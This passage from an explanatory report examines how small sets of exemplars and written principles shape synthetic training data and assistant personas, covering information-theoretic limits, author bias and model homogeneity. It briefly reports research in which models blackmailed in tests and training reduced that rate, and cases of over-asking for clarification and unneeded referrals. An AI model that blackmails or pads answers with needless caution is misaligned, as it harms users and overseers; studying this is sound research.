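Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories and on documents about the constitution. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. We can't compare this directly with the 1% for the advice data, because the starting models and tests were different. The models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. But they still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they hadn't fully adopted the persona they could describe.

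To find out whether such gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model and gave each the same reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from Anthropic, reports that the versions that started out more aligned than the others stayed more aligned throughout. This was a favourable test, because the training tasks themselves rewarded harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would protect a model whose later training rewards cheating.

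OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a different result from a less favourable test. One copy of a model similar to o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose well, and another on documents in which they choose badly. Both copies were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not on safety. They still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but not consistently in chat or on average in agentic tasks. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on the bad choices behaved better.

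These documents gave the fictional AIs' reasons for their choices but didn't explain a model spec, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed. Any of these differences from Anthropic's set-up, or the later training itself, could explain the result. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also found that training on documents about compassion towards animals lost its advantage over other methods after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning.

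### When demonstrations teach too much

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted both methods for Gemini 3 Flash and had more success with chat demonstrations. The demonstrations improved the model's behaviour on all four safety tests, which were quite unlike the training data, while documents helped on most of them. Early models trained on documents could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

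This is closer to Anthropic's findings than it sounds, because both companies used written principles to produce better examples. Google DeepMind's generator also had written traits in its prompt, and a model rewrote each answer to fit them.

The Gemini experiments also show how a set of reasonable examples can teach the wrong rule. To teach Gemini to take the right amount of initiative, the researchers generated conversations in which the assistant asked users to clarify vague requests. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" The set had too few conversations in which the assistant simply answered.

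The researchers suggest that a model that sees "if X, then Y" often enough can reduce its loss by learning "always do Y". They had the best results with a document that also explained when one trait should give way to another, although they didn't test the effect of that explanation separately. For the company, this means four exemplars with firm recommendations could produce an assistant that recommends something even when it has no basis to.

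### Reasons and examples inside a prompt

These studies compare kinds of training data, so they provide only indirect evidence about exemplars. Other experiments have varied examples and instructions within a prompt, but they measured classification, reasoning or judgement instead of the values in a generated dataset.

The closest to a cheese experiment inside a prompt is by Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled texts that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either opinion or subject. The researchers then used texts such as positive restaurant reviews to find out which rule the model had adopted. If $h$ is the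 intended rule and $f(x)$ is the model's label for text $x$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = h(x_i)],$$

the share of $n$ test texts that the model labels as $h$ would. They tried several ways of making the intended rule clearer. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points. The usual rule is the one a dataset's labels normally stand for, such as toxicity, and the alternative is some other feature, such as length.

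| Change to the prompt | Base model, usual rule | Tuned model, usual rule | Base model, alternative | Tuned model, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction that states the rule | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation in each example | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the examples fit only the intended rule | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

An instruction had almost no effect on the base model but worked well for the instruction-tuned one. Explanations within the examples helped both models. These explanations were formulaic, such as "the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1". They identified the relevant feature without justifying its use. The reasoning in SELF-ALIGN's exemplars has a similar function.

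None of the changes reliably overcame a strong bias. The tuned model kept sorting reviews by opinion even when the instruction named punctuation as the criterion, and even when half the examples were inconsistent with sorting by opinion.

For tasks with a correct answer, choosing good examples can matter more than polishing the instructions. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on more than 20 difficult reasoning tasks. Well-chosen examples with only the instruction "Let's think step by step" beat elaborately optimized instructions with random examples. Optimizing both worked best. Some of the optimized instructions themselves contained examples, which contributed more than the rest of the text.

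However, the models wrote these examples themselves, and the researchers selected combinations by how many validation questions the model answered correctly with them. The company has no such score for frankness, so people would have to judge which exemplars produced better advice, either directly or by writing a rubric.

### Examples for an AI judge

The most direct comparison on preferences comes from AI feedback, where a model judges pairs of answers, as in Constitutional AI. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, varied both the instructions and the number of examples in its prompt, and measured how often it agreed with human judges.

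| Instructions | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

Examples improved agreement only on harmlessness. For summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement to 69.8%. The researchers also tried ten different examples, one at a time, with the short instructions, and the best only matched the score without an example.

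Each score rests on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, which gives a standard error of a little under one point, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. The gain of 2.7 points on harmlessness with short instructions is more convincing. The researchers suggest that the judge could already recognize a good summary or a helpful answer, so examples were only a distraction. People disagree more about what is harmful, and examples may have shown what these particular annotators considered harmful. But when the judge had detailed instructions and reasoned before choosing, examples slightly lowered agreement on harmlessness too.

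*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) found that examples worked much better than written guidelines. It tested language models on making decisions as a particular community would, such as whether to remove a comment from a Reddit forum or how toxic a post was. One prompt supplied the written guidelines. In the other, a program retrieved similar past cases, and the model identified the true precedents and based its decision on how they had been decided. In four of five groups, the precedents made decisions significantly more accurate, by 21 to 33 percentage points. People also improved by 16 to 23 points when they used precedents instead of guidelines.

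The gains were significant only when the precedents were binding, so that the model couldn't review them and then decide as it liked. The program also found new precedents for every case, and retrieving more usually helped. Five fixed exemplars aren't binding in this way, and they stay the same for every case.

### What a good exemplar settles

Chen and Zhang's results still give a good argument for examples. Communities often have unwritten norms, and their guidelines may be vague or contradict each other. A past decision shows how members resolved a case, including considerations they might not have been able to put into words. Similarly, the staff member with the four exemplars may know that an answer about a flatmate is too hesitant without being able to write a rule for how hesitant it should be.

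A legal precedent also provides a rule, which a bare example lacks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* distinguishes the holding of a case, which supplies the rule for later cases, from its facts, which illustrate how to apply it. A judge needs both to decide whether a new case is similar in the ways that matter. If an exemplar contains only the answer, the generator must infer the rule from the example.

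The training studies also favour combining the two. Li and colleagues got their lowest rates from documents and demonstrations together, and Anthropic judges that teaching principles along with demonstrations is the most effective strategy. These results make it sensible to use both exemplars and written reasons by default, though they don't prove that the same holds for five exemplars and a page of principles. A reason adds only a sentence or two, and the pipeline can remove it before the student trains.

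The company could therefore add the bakery question as a fifth exemplar, with an answer that tells the user to go ahead. This would show that its assistant doesn't always prefer the safer choice. To discourage the generator from giving the same advice to everyone, a note before the answer could explain that this user has two years of savings to fall back on, and that the assistant would advise waiting if a family depended on the salary.

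## How much human information do so few exemplars carry?

With the bakery question added, the company has five exemplars and a page of rules, and it wants to generate 20,000 answers from them. Most of the content in those answers must come from somewhere other than the staff member who wrote the prompt, a claim that information theory makes precise.

### A limit on what the dataset can contain

Let $V$ stand for the author's choices about how the assistant should behave, $T$ for the text of the prompt, $D$ for the dataset and $\theta$ for the student's weights. The author's choices shape the prompt, the generator turns the prompt into a dataset, and training turns the dataset into a student. If the choices reach the dataset only through the prompt, the data-processing inequality gives

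$$I(V;\theta) \le I(V;D) \le I(V;T) \le H(T).$$

The mutual information $I(V;D)$ is the average number of bits a reader of the dataset learns about the author's choices. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify the prompt among all those the author might have written. With the generator fixed, the dataset therefore can't contain more information about the author's choices than the author put into the prompt, however many records the generator writes.

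Suppose 300 of the 20,000 answers are about tattoos. Someone who studied all 300 would learn a lot about what the generator writes on tattoos after seeing the exemplars, but nothing about the staff member's own opinion of tattoos that the prompt didn't already reveal.

Extra records can still be useful. When Honovich and colleagues trained student models on between 250 and 64,000 of their records, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of records. All the records came from the same 15 examples, so the later ones can have added little about the people who wrote those examples. They mostly contained what the generator had learned elsewhere.

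The limit covers only information that passes through the prompt. If the staff member also writes the list of requests or the filter's rubric, the information in those texts counts separately.

### Estimating the bits

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter. From their success rate, he estimated that English carries about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The table uses one bit per character and, for InstructGPT, an assumed four characters per token.

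| What people wrote or judged | Size | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2021 prompt | 4,600 words, about 25,000 characters | 25,000 bits (3 kilobytes) |
| SELF-ALIGN's rules and exemplars | 1,700–1,800 tokens, about 6,500 characters | 6,500 bits (0.8 kilobytes) |
| InstructGPT's written answers | about 620,000 tokens | 2.5 million bits (310 kilobytes) |
| InstructGPT's rankings | 33,207 sets of answers | at most 150,000–610,000 bits (19–77 kilobytes) |

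Shannon's range alone would put SELF-ALIGN's prompt at 4,000 to 8,500 bits. The true figure is probably towards the low end, because the text is repetitive. All six passages of "internal thoughts" open with the same sentence, and every exemplar ends with the user saying "Good job! Clear context" and an automatic thank-you. A reader who has seen these lines once can predict them. Many of the remaining bits encode details unrelated to conduct, such as the six numbers to be sorted or the alpaca's Latin name. But the estimate leaves out the 195 seed prompts, which people also wrote.

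InstructGPT is the usual comparison. Sun and colleagues count 77,000 annotations for it and fewer than 300 lines for their own method. That total combines three sets of training prompts reported by Ouyang and colleagues. Contractors wrote answers for 12,725 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,207, but the other 31,144 had no human labels. Some of the written answers also overlap, because a contractor could write one instruction with several worked cases, which a program then turned into several training examples.

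The rankings carry less information than one would expect from their number. Contractors ordered between four and nine outputs at a time, and an ordering of $K$ items conveys at most $\log_2 K!$ bits, which is 4.6 bits for four outputs and 18.5 for nine. The contractors also agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If each contractor reports a common view with independent errors, that agreement rate implies an error rate of about 16%, so one comparison of two answers conveys only about a third of a bit about the common view.

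Even so, the written answers alone contain nearly 400 times as much information as SELF-ALIGN's prompt.

### Records per exemplar

The next table compares records per exemplar across five methods.

| Pipeline | Generator | Exemplars | Records | Records per exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF-INSTRUCT | Base model | 175 | 52,445 | 300 |
| Unnatural Instructions, core | Tuned model | 15 | 68,478 | 4,565 |
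| Unnatural Instructions, rephrased | Tuned model | 15 | 240,670 | 16,045 |
| SALMON, before filtering | Base model | 6 | about 150,000 | 25,000 |
| SELF-ALIGN, second stage | Base model | 5 | 258,878 | 51,776 |
| SELF-ALIGN, verbose cloning | Model trained on the second stage | 5 | 358,777 | 71,755 |
| Constitutional AI, revisions | Tuned model | 5 | about 731,000 | 146,000 |

For InstructGPT's written answers the figure would be about 1, since each answer is itself a training record.

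Several of these ratios make the method look better than it is because they leave out some of the human input. The rephrasing step in Unnatural Instructions used additional hand-made examples, some of them from an existing collection. Sun and colleagues count six exemplars for SALMON, but that count excludes the 160,000 human judgements behind its reward model. Each judgement carries at most one bit, so together they could carry up to about 25 times as much information as SELF-ALIGN's whole prompt.

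A high ratio of records to exemplars is also cheap and easy to produce. Honovich and colleagues put the cost of a core record at two cents in December 2022, compared with at least fifty cents for one written by a person. Anyone can double the number of records per exemplar by running the generator longer, without further human thought.

### A few bits can have a large effect

People can strongly influence such a dataset through choices that contain little information.

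Ten bits are enough to pick one persona out of a thousand, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. In the earlier odds calculation, three exemplars, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, supply almost that much evidence. A single bit can matter just as much. The company's two versions of the exemplar about the dying grandfather differ in whether the assistant takes a position. Reading the dataset can reveal at most one bit about which version the company used, yet the share of answers that give an opinion could differ between the two datasets by one percentage point or by eighty.

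In SELF-ALIGN, Sun and colleagues picked a month as their assistant's knowledge cutoff, and that month turned up in answers on quite different subjects. Picking one month out of five years takes about six bits of information.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how little information it takes to adapt a model to a task. The hypothesis in the title is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. To make this testable, they define the complexity of a task $\tau$ for a model with weights $\theta_0$ as

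$$C(\tau_\delta \mid \theta_0) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_\tau(P_{\theta_0}) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score $\delta$ when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights, and all of these count towards its length. The model itself and standard software libraries don't. When the program contains a prompt, the model helps to compress it, so words that the model would have predicted anyway cost very little.

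Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. For Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) were enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. That is less than the estimate for SELF-ALIGN's prompt. Other results needed more, in some cases about 151 kilobytes.

Critics of the hypothesis, Lambert among them, object that scores on many tasks keep rising through long post-training. The definition allows for this because each target score has its own complexity, and the last few points can require far more information than the first seventy. A greater limitation here is that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, tasks on which a model can be right or wrong, or at least better or worse. Their results make it plausible that a kilobyte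 of exemplars could select a persona, but they didn't test personas.

### The generator supplies the rest

When exemplars select a persona that the generator has already learned, they work much like a library call number, which can identify one book among a million even though the person who assigned it wrote none of the book.

How many bits this takes depends on the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared versions of the same models with random weights, after pre-training and after post-training. Pre-training made strong scores possible, but reaching a pre-trained model's best scores could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores, because the developers' earlier work had made those particular behaviours easier to elicit. A persona that post-training discourages may take more bits to elicit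 than it did before.

This also explains how an author can influence thousands of answers with so few bits, and why that influence is imprecise. A generator may face a thousand questions of conduct, such as whether to give an opinion on loans, tattoos or a friend's wedding speech. If the answers were unrelated, ten bits could settle only ten of them. But the generator has learned from people's writing that those who are frank about money are often frank about other things, so its answers are related. An author who asks for frankness about money therefore gets frankness about tattoos too, along with anything else the generator learned to associate with frank people, perhaps impatience or swearing.

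In a broader sense, the dataset contains a lot of human information, most of it from people other than Honovich and colleagues. Sun and colleagues make a related point about Alpaca and Vicuna, which learned from OpenAI's models and so indirectly depend on the human supervision behind those models. The same applies to Unnatural Instructions, whose generator was a tuned version of GPT-3. Honovich and colleagues used 15 examples, but that count excludes the human work that made their method possible. Using the original GPT-3 throughout changed the student's score far more than swapping the examples did.

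### What a count of exemplars misses

Two prompts with five exemplars each may take very different amounts of work to write. One author might write all five in an afternoon and never revise them. Another might try thirty drafts on the generator, read the outputs and keep the five that work best.

Ouyang and colleagues held a small contest of this kind to find a good prompt for plain GPT-3, so that they could compare it fairly with InstructGPT. Two of them each spent an hour experimenting with the model and submitted their two best prompts. The winner was the prompt that earned the highest score from the reward model, which had been trained on the contractors' rankings. The winning prompt therefore reflects the contractors' preferences as well as its author's, and neither can be inferred from the number of examples it contains.

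Choosing the best of $n$ candidates adds at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so the final choice among four prompts added at most two bits. Such choices can still matter. Honovich and colleagues presented the same kind of examples in three ways. Student models scored 48.7 when the examples had numbered headings, 47.5 when they had none, and 46.9 with the longest prompt, which also explained in full sentences what it wanted. Picking the best of the three adds at most 1.6 bits.

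Redrafting makes more of a prompt's text reflect its author's decisions, although the final text still limits how much information the prompt can carry. Many details in a first draft are accidents, like the slip "2. or by watching" in SELF-ALIGN's weather exemplar. An author who has seen that slip in a hundred outputs will remove it.

Selecting from the generator's output adds human information that isn't in the prompt. If the company generates eight datasets and keeps the one it likes best, that choice adds at most three bits. If a reviewer accepts or rejects each of 500 records, those decisions add at most 500 bits, perhaps a quarter of what the five exemplars contain. Program length has a similar limitation, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the finished program and not the search that found it.

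### "A thorough examination"

Sun and colleagues' method depends on little text, and they suggest in a footnote that a wider group of stakeholders should eventually rework its principles. Since the principles involve so few bits, they add, "a thorough examination of these bits is warranted".

The footnote concerns only the 16 principles, which by a rough count take up about a third of the prompt's characters. The exemplars take up nearly all the rest. The argument applies at least as well to the exemplars, which influenced Dromedary's answers in ways that none of the principles specified.

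This is a good argument, because a small prompt is both influential and easy to examine. A person can read SELF-ALIGN's prompt in about five minutes, and a leave-one-out test of its 16 principles and 5 exemplars would take only 21 extra runs on a sample of requests.

The effect of exemplars depends on the generator, so reading them closely is not enough. The machine-learning researchers who read Ye and colleagues' small training sets did only slightly better than chance at identifying the hidden behaviour. A committee could approve every word of the company's five exemplars and still be surprised by the answers about tattoos, so it would need to read a sample of those answers too.

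## Who writes the exemplars, and what does their small number imply?

In the published methods, the researchers who designed a pipeline usually wrote its exemplars too. Two Anthropic researchers wrote the fourteen conversations of 2021, in a way Askell and colleagues call ad hoc. Wang and colleagues wrote the 175 SELF-INSTRUCT tasks with their labmates. For SELF-ALIGN, Sun and seven colleagues brainstormed the 16 principles, taking ideas from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and wrote the five exemplars, one of which asks who the paper's first author is. These people wrote exemplars because they were doing the research, and nobody had chosen them to represent an assistant's future users.

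Some of the exemplar writers also wrote the tests. Several members of Wang's group wrote 252 instructions to test their model on practical tasks, then graded its answers themselves. They knew exactly what each instruction meant, but any kind of request the group had overlooked would be missing from both the training tasks and the test.

### What developers disclose

Developers disclose more about who writes their principles than about who writes their examples. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. It also acknowledges external reviewers. Kaplan and one other person wrote the 2021 conversations, and Askell was the first author of the paper that tested them. So two of the people who shaped Anthropic's first assistant persona also helped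 define its current one more than four years later.

Anthropic wants all its other training and guidance to be consistent with the constitution, so the people who wrote it have more influence than any single exemplar writer. But the constitution's credits cover only the document, not the demonstrations that people or models write from it. In a pipeline without worked examples, such as the one in *Teaching Claude Why*, the people who write the principles do much of the exemplar writers' work, and the model supplies the cases.

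Exemplar writers are easier to identify in academic projects than in commercial ones. In *Open Character Training*, for instance, the researchers wrote the persona statements and the sample requests. For most commercial pipelines, outsiders can't tell whether a prompt contains exemplars, let alone who wrote them.

### Larger groups of contributors

Other projects involved far more people.

| Project | Who contributed | What they contributed |
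|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2021 prompt | 2 researchers | 14 conversations |
| SELF-ALIGN | 8 researchers | 16 principles, 5 exemplars, 20 seed prompts |
| InstructGPT | 40 contractors | Answers to about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 |
| PRISM | 1,396 participants | 8,011 conversations with models |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | About 153,000 messages, 461,000 quality ratings |
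| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 233,319 comparisons of answers |

The PRISM figures come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which collected feedback from people in many countries. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, an open project whose volunteers wrote both sides of conversations in 35 languages.

A large pool of writers can still be narrow. A small number of very active volunteers wrote a significant share of OpenAssistant's messages. Most of the 270 contributors who answered a survey were men. Spanish was one of the two main languages because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised the project.

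The volunteers also followed written guidelines that asked for polite, concise, friendly and safety-aware answers, and Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the data followed these guidelines closely. The few people who wrote the guidelines therefore influenced thousands of volunteers, much as an exemplar's author influences a generator, though each volunteer could interpret the guidelines differently.

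### Errors that don't average out

The concern is that only a few people write the exemplars, but the generator reuses them for tens of thousands of records, and the student model trained on those records may have millions of users. A mistake or slant in the exemplars would bias the records in the same direction every time.

Ordinary statistics show why the size of the dataset doesn't help. Suppose that authors differ in how strongly they lean towards, say, caution, with a standard deviation of $s$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two authors' leanings, $\sigma$ the random variation between records, $n$ the number of authors and $N$ the number of records. If the generator weighs all authors equally, the variance of the dataset's average slant is

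$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Generating more records shrinks only the last term. With one author, the rest is $s^2$, however large $N$ is. With forty independent authors, it falls to $s^2/40$. But if the authors tend to have similar biases, it can't fall below $\rho s^2$.

Forecasting shows how much this correlation matters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, but by 32% if the correlation is 0.2. For three colleagues who write exemplars in the same office, the correlation is probably between these two values.

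A slant may also spread beyond its original subject. The constitution gives the example of teaching Claude to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. Askell, Carlsmith and their co-authors worry that Claude would conclude it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They present this as their current understanding of training and give no measurement. If they are right, an unnecessary referral in one of the company's exemplars could also make its assistant more defensive about loans and tattoos.

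### One slanted author among five or forty

Suppose five people each write one of the company's five exemplars. One of them refers every user to a professional, and the other four never do. Now suppose instead that forty people write one exemplar each, and again only one of them makes referrals. The table shows how many of the 20,000 answers would include a referral under three assumptions about the generator.

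| Effect of the slanted exemplar | One of five | One of forty, all in every prompt | One of forty, five drawn for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator copies it in proportion to its share | 4,000 | 500 | 500 |
| It determines every answer written with it in the prompt | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| The generator follows only the majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row fits the available measurements best. Recasens and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship for rows of personal data. In Unnatural Instructions, one in three exemplars had a "Constraints" field, as did 31% of the records. The second row is an extreme case, but a strong exemplar could come close to it if the others contain little about the subject. In that case, drawing a few exemplars at random limits the damage, because most prompts don't contain the slanted one.

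The comparison also assumes that exactly one author in each group has the habit, which favours the larger group. If one in ten people in the office has it, then on average 10% of the exemplars will show it, whether five people write them or forty. Having more authors only reduces the risk of an unlucky selection. With five authors, there is an 8% chance that at least two have the habit, so that it appears in 40% or more of the exemplars. With forty, the chance of reaching 40% is less than one in a million. More authors protect against one person's quirks, but not against a view that most of the office shares.

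The same arithmetic applies if someone alters an exemplar on purpose. A short prompt is easier to tamper with than a large dataset, but also easier to protect, because the company can log every edit and require a second person to approve it.

### The same 175 tasks in several models

The same exemplars can also be used to train more than one model. For *Alpaca* (2023), Stanford CRFM prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with the 175 SELF-INSTRUCT tasks and generated 52,000 demonstrations. Sun and colleagues used the same tasks to generate most of Dromedary's requests. Counting the original SELF-INSTRUCT data, the three projects generated about 372,000 instructions from 175 tasks written in one university laboratory, or more than 2,100 per task.

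The shared exemplars mainly influenced which situations the datasets covered. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003 and Dromedary's from LLaMA, so the two models had different sources for their manner and opinions. If the laboratory never thought to include a question about, say, a religious obligation, all three datasets might have few such questions, but the answers could still differ between datasets.

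Wang and colleagues worried that their procedure might amplify social biases. Two of the eight sample tasks in each prompt came from the model's own earlier output, so a bias in the first tasks it generated could carry over into later ones.

The dataset a developer reuses affects a model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models on either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They asked the trained models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat raised the probability that a small Llama model took a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points.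 Language models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the difference is probably due more to those models than to Alpaca's 175 hand-written seed tasks.

### Do shared exemplars make models alike?

If many developers borrow each other's exemplars and data, their models might end up sounding the same. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, with 50 answers per request from each model. For pairs of different models, the average similarity between their answers' embeddings ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising".

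Jiang and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because developers keep their training details secret. They suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data as possible explanations. Shared exemplars would be a special case of either.

The similarity is less dramatic than it looks. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one calling time a river and the other calling it a thief. Such pairs already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a subject, a length and a chatty tone.

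Some convergence remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Of 2,150 answers in the original study to a request for a metaphor involving time, 90% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect one but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

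A more detailed comparison counts against shared exemplars as the main cause. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 features of their answers. For each feature they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}},$$

where $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average difference between two answers by the same model to the same request, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the difference between answers by two models, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the difference between answers picked at random from all models and requests. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. A score of 0 means that they differ as much as random answers.

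The score was 0.91 for overall meaning, 0.24 for the use of headings, 0.12 for how answers open and 0.10 for how they close. Generators copy openings, closings and layout from exemplars more readily than other features, as Dromedary's repeated "As an AI language model" shows. If the same exemplars had shaped all these models, their openings should match, but openings are among the features that differ most between them. Later training could have erased the similarities, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

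Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Answers by the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while answers by different models became less alike on 14 of 21. In the two training pipelines they examined, each model's own conventions appeared during supervised fine-tuning. A developer's exemplars may therefore help explain why its model repeats itself, but may do little to explain why models from different companies produce the same ideas.

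Those common ideas may come from pre-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base Llama model on about 1,000 records, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, yet the trained model still favoured one comparison for each of these subjects except hope. When they added one example that used the favoured comparison, that comparison appeared in 48–92% of the answers. One example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted that comparison only after five to seven copies.

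Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their first result shows that models can converge without any shared exemplars. The sandwich result is less reassuring, because seven copies are less than 1% of their training data, and an exemplar's habit can easily appear in a much larger share of a synthetic dataset.

Other shared causes are plausible. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web data and similar architectures, training objectives, and alignment procedures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often on wrong answers if they have the same developer or architecture or are similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, which would be odd if borrowed exemplars were the main reason.

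### Narrow values

Similar values would be more worrying than similar metaphors. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests. If the request came from someone struggling with a loss, one answer might offer spiritual comfort and another secular advice. The researchers scored the choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

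In every country, people's preferences were spread widely over both scales. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of the human preferences fell. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the participants chose from model-written answers that the researchers had selected to represent opposite values, whereas the models had to write an answer from scratch. If the participants had written their own answers, many might have written something neutral.

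One would expect this pattern if small teams with similar outlooks wrote the exemplars at every company, but also if the models learned their values from similar English text or from each other's output. Some of the models gave more traditional answers in Hindi, which suggests that the language of the training text plays a part.

### How good are the replies?

Defenders of small prompts can point out that a few pages are easy to inspect. At ten seconds per message, reading everything the OpenAssistant volunteers wrote would take more than 420 hours. OpenAI never released the 77,000 annotations that Sun and colleagues count for InstructGPT, so outsiders couldn't check them. The 2021 prompt, the SELF-INSTRUCT tasks and the SELF-ALIGN exemplars are all public, so anyone can find the wrong cutoff date in one of them. This defense is sound for published exemplars, but not for those a company keeps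 private.

Another reply is that the generator's training may outweigh the exemplars, as it can when the generator is a finished assistant. But then the same concern applies to another small group, the people who trained the generator, because their choices affect every customer who uses it to write data.

Some direct evidence suggests that later training may not correct a slant. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's values, and that preference training on a standard dataset seldom changed them much. In such datasets, the better and worse answers to a question usually express the same values, so training on them does little to shift the model's values. Some changes were larger, though, and with one method the probability of a supportive stance on climate change rose by 27 points. Preference training could also change a model's values when the researchers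 built data in which the two answers took clearly different positions.

Raters can therefore correct a slant only if they are offered a real choice, and a slanted model may not produce one. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from the same model and found that only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. If all four answers refer the user to a professional, even raters who dislike referrals have to choose one of them.

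### Drawing examples from several groups

In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to take different people's views into account when choosing exemplars. They recruited 544 Americans from four groups: religious Democrats, non-religious Democrats, religious Republicans and non-religious Republicans. Participants rated five kinds of answer to contentious questions: a refusal, brief facts, detailed facts, several perspectives and an opinion.

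For a new question $x$, an ordinary program would retrieve the most similar earlier questions as exemplars. SPICA also considers what the group thought of the answers to each earlier question $x'$. It gives each one a score,

$$w_d\,d(x,x') + w_s\,g_{\text{stability}}(x') + w_c\,g_{\text{contrast}}(x') + c,$$

where $d$ is the difference in meaning between the questions. Stability is high when members of the group agree with each other about the answers, and contrast is high when they strongly prefer some answers to others. The researchers fitted the weights so that the score predicts how badly an earlier question's ratings would match the group's ratings for the new one.

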